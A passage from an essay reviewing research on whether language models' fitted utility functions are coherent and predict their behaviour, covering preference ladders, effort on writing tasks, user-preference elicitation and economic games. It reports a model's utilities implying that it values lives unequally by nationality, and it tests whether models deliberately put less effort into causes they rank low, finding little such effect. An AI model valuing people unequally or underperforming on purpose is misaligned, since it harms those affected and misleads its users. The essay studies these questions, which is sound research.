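| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The average over all 16 set-ups was 59.5%. Reasoning helped the GPT-5.4 models a lot and the next two models slightly, but GLM-4.5 did worse with it.

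These results also weaken the claim that coherence grows with scale. The middle-sized GPT-5.4 model did better than the largest, with or without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much less capable model, scored 60.0% without reasoning, well above GPT-5.4's 41.3%. The comparison within the GPT-5.4 family is weaker evidence than it seems, because developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that this training may itself make a model more coherent.

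The measure is arguably too strict, because one small dip in any of a curve's six steps makes it fail. If each step had an independent 8% chance of a dip, only 61% of curves would have none, so the average result is what one would expect from a model that gets 92% of the steps right. The results look much better on less strict measures. On average, the closest curve that only rises or only falls accounted for 93% of the variation in win rates. A simple formula that used the rung and the comparison statement also predicted answers that Ajayi and colleagues had held back. Given one answer in which the model chose the ladder outcome and one in which it didn't, the formula gave the first a higher probability about 92% of the time, compared with 66% when the rungs were shuffled.

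The measure is too lenient in one respect. A model that always rejected the ladder outcome, however good it became, would get a perfect score because a flat curve never dips. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest share of curves without a dip, but the lowest share with a statistically clear upward trend, at 58%. Some flat curves are sensible, since no improvement to a generator should make it preferable to curing a disease. But flat curves show only that the model didn't contradict itself, not that it responded to the improvement.

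Flaws in the ladders could also explain the results. GPT-5.5 checked whether each step changed only the intended feature, and just nine of the original 146 ladders clearly passed at every step. Another 115 were inconclusive, and Ajayi and colleagues kept those that passed the other checks. But when the models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time on average, and GPT-5.4 without reasoning did so 99% of the time. A model can therefore recognise that one generator is better than another and still choose the better one less often against the same alternative.

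If such a dip crosses 50%, it creates a cycle in which the model prefers the better generator to the worse one, the worse one to some third outcome, and that third outcome to the better generator. Cycles were very rare among the original outcomes in the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, but that doesn't guarantee they will stay rare as more outcomes are added.

On the choice-summary view, the question is how much error a useful summary can contain. The fitted trends predict roughly how a model will respond to an improvement, but they aren't reliable at every step. The dips are harder to explain if the utilities record stable valuations, since a stable valuation of generators should show up whatever the alternative is. Dips were most common on subjects such as personal freedom, where they might instead reflect options that the model can't rank. But only three of the 100 ladders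 concerned personal freedom, which is too few to tell.

### Does a model work harder for what it prefers?

Some of the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted are disturbing. GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. How much this matters depends partly on whether the utilities affect anything besides answers to questions about such trades.

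In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first fitted utility functions for seven models, using the same method as Mazeika and colleagues. The outcomes included saving a certain number of people from a given country, saving animals and adopting a policy. The functions predicted 94.4% of held-out comparisons, and no model fell below 88.9% on any subject.

The models then did four kinds of writing task: essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Each task was a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry was the best. In one version of the task, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Three other language models, which were not shown the outcomes, judged which of the two pieces was better.

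If the utilities worked as incentives, the pieces written for highly ranked outcomes should have won more often. They won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. Zhou and Ackerman used the same tasks and judges to test three other changes to the instructions:

| Comparison | Share of wins for the first version |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
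| Direct request for effort against no such request | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

The models could evidently write better when asked to, and the judges could tell. The models were not already doing their best for low-ranked outcomes, since even their work for highly ranked outcomes was no better than their work under the ordinary instructions in the effort experiment, and asking for effort had clearly improved on that. Larger differences in utility did not lead to better work, and the models wrote no better when they could save 1,000 human lives than when nothing was at stake. Letting them reason before writing their essays gave the same result.

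It is less clear that the quality of someone's work is good evidence of what they value. A translator may care much more about one client's charity than another's and still translate equally well for both, because she thinks every client deserves her best work. Developers train language models to do much the same. An assistant that put less effort into causes it ranked lower would be a worse assistant, so training may have removed a link between values and effort that exists in most people.

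A model might also doubt that the sponsor exists, or that a better essay would make much difference to the result. Hausman's account of preferences allows for this, since it holds that a preference causes action only in combination with beliefs. But a mentalist who gives this explanation needs independent evidence about what the model believes. Otherwise they could explain away any result that conflicted with the fitted utilities. The models wrote worse essays for harmful causes, so they didn't simply ignore what was at stake. But they may have done this because they were trained not to help with harm, without considering the consequences.

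Other behaviour may reflect a model's preferences better than its task performance does. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Katarina Slama and colleagues, who found that models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, while the effects of those preferences on task performance were mixed or absent. People's preferences also affect some kinds of behaviour more than others. Someone who prefers one party to control the Senate will probably vote for it but won't necessarily drive more carefully on the way to the polling station. A more direct test would let a model choose which sponsor to write for when the one it prefers sets a harder task.

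Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences of this kind aren't necessarily a safety concern. That seems right for the quality of ordinary writing. It wouldn't be reassuring if a model were to decide which patients to treat first, because that decision is much closer to the original questions about whose lives to save. They also left out the strongest models because of their cost.

This experiment poses little problem for the choice-summary view, because the functions summarised one kind of choice and predicted more choices of that kind very well. People who hold this view only have to give up the idea that a function fitted to answers will also predict other behaviour. Mentalists have more to explain, because they expect a valuation to affect more than one kind of behaviour. Either these models' utilities aren't valuations, or something prevents the valuations from affecting effort.

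### Answering on someone else's behalf

Developers also use language models to estimate what a particular person would want. The user describes their preferences in ordinary language, the model converts the description into numbers, and another program fits a utility function to those numbers and uses it to choose an option, such as a flight or a flat. In this case, the function is meant to represent the user's values rather than the model's.

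In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether one utility function can fit the answers of six models to two kinds of question. For the first kind, they asked for the most the user would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. For the second, they presented two priced offers and asked how much the price of the second would have to change for the user to be indifferent between them.

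If the user's utility for an offer is the value of the item minus its price, the two kinds of answer should agree. Suppose flight A costs $300 and flight B costs $400, and the model answers that the user would pay up to $350 for A and up to $500 for B. A would then leave the user $50 better off and B $100 better off, so B's price could rise by $50 before the user stopped preferring it. If the model's answer to the direct question is that B would have to be $20 cheaper to match A, the two methods recommend different flights.

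Ford and colleagues asked every question 15 times and averaged the answers, which removes much of the random variation. They then found the function that came closest to all the averages. The function could give each item any value, so a poor fit couldn't come from using the wrong formula to combine, say, price and journey time. Depending on the model, the typical error was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and between 18.9% and 44.9% for hotels.

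An error of 2% of the rent might not matter to someone choosing an apartment, but errors as large as those for hotels would. We can't conclude that models understand hotels less well, though, because the hotel questions had a different design, with only three rooms at three prices each. One possible reason for the gap is that the question about two offers mentions prices and the question about a single item doesn't. A model that took a high price as a sign of quality, as Ann may have done with her rice and beans, would value the same room differently in the two questions.

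The two kinds of question gave detectably different answers in 42% to 88% of the comparisons, depending on the model, and clearly favoured opposite offers in 2% to 13%. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students similarly chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. Asking a model the same question more often would measure each of the conflicting answers more precisely, but would not resolve the conflict.

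Ford and colleagues had no human data, so they could test whether a model's answers agreed with each other but not whether they agreed with the user. A model could give consistent answers that the user would reject, or inconsistent answers because it imitates people well, since people's stated prices are inconsistent too. Ford and colleagues suggest putting the same questions to the people who wrote the descriptions. This would show which kind of question gets model answers closer to what people say they want, and whether the models are any less consistent than those people.

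Until then, a developer who asks only one kind of question will get a function that looks coherent because the data could not contradict it. On the choice-summary view, neither function is more correct than the other unless the user actually chooses a room. A mentalist can treat both answers as flawed evidence about the user, but needs to know what errors each kind of question produces before combining them.

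### Fitting values and mistakes together

*Utility Engineering* treats departures from the fitted utilities as random noise. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* follows the mentalist approach more closely by fitting a model's values and several kinds of mistake together. The values are weights on the environment, the model's own earnings, its partner's earnings and the gap between the two earnings. The mistakes include careless choices, a tendency to repeat the last move and a failure to think beyond the current round.

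Games can separate some of these explanations. Suppose two players each receive 10 tokens a round and can put them into a shared fund. Each token put in returns 0.5 to the player who gave it and 0.8 to the partner, so a player who gives all 10 loses 5 tokens that round. But if the partner copies the player's last move, the player gains 8 tokens from the partner's contribution in the next round. A selfish player who thinks ahead will therefore give, while one who considers only the current round won't. In the last round the partner has no chance to reciprocate, so only a player who cares about something besides their own tokens has a reason to give.

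In the study, three language models played three games of up to five rounds and completed 15 sets of short choice tasks, such as dividing money between themselves and someone else. Researchers had already used ten of these sets with people.

When the models had no instructions about what to value, they gave their partner's earnings about as much weight as their own in the short tasks, but almost none in the games. Poor planning can't explain this difference, because it was still there in the last round. In every game, the models ended that round with more for themselves than their choices in the short tasks would predict.

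The researchers also told the models to play characters with set priorities, such as caring only about the environment. A function fitted to a character's choices in one game, including its mistakes, usually predicted the character's choices in another game at least as accurately as assuming that the character would play perfectly according to its instructions. This is better evidence for a utility function than a good fit, because the function predicted choices under different rules without being adjusted.

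However, all three games used tokens, a few rounds and a partner whose strategy the model knew in advance, so the success may not extend to very different situations. The fitted values also sometimes differed between games. For characters who were supposed to care only about the environment, the average weight on the environment was 0.99 in a game about preventing a shared loss but 0.42 in a game about harvesting a shared resource.

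The success also depended on fitting values and mistakes together. This predicted new choices within a game better than either fitting only the values and assuming nearly perfect play or keeping the instructed values and fitting only the mistakes. But a model that gives little to the fund may care little about its partner or may fail to think ahead, and the researchers acknowledge that fitting both doesn't establish a unique way to separate values from mistakes. A system meant to serve the player's values needs that separation, even though predicting the next move doesn't require it.

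The failure of the short tasks is the result least likely to apply to people. Psychologists and economists trust such tasks because people's scores are reliable and predict their choices when real money is at stake. Language models' choices depend much more on the wording and setting of the question, so a task that can measure a lasting trait in people may measure little more than a model's reaction to the prompt.
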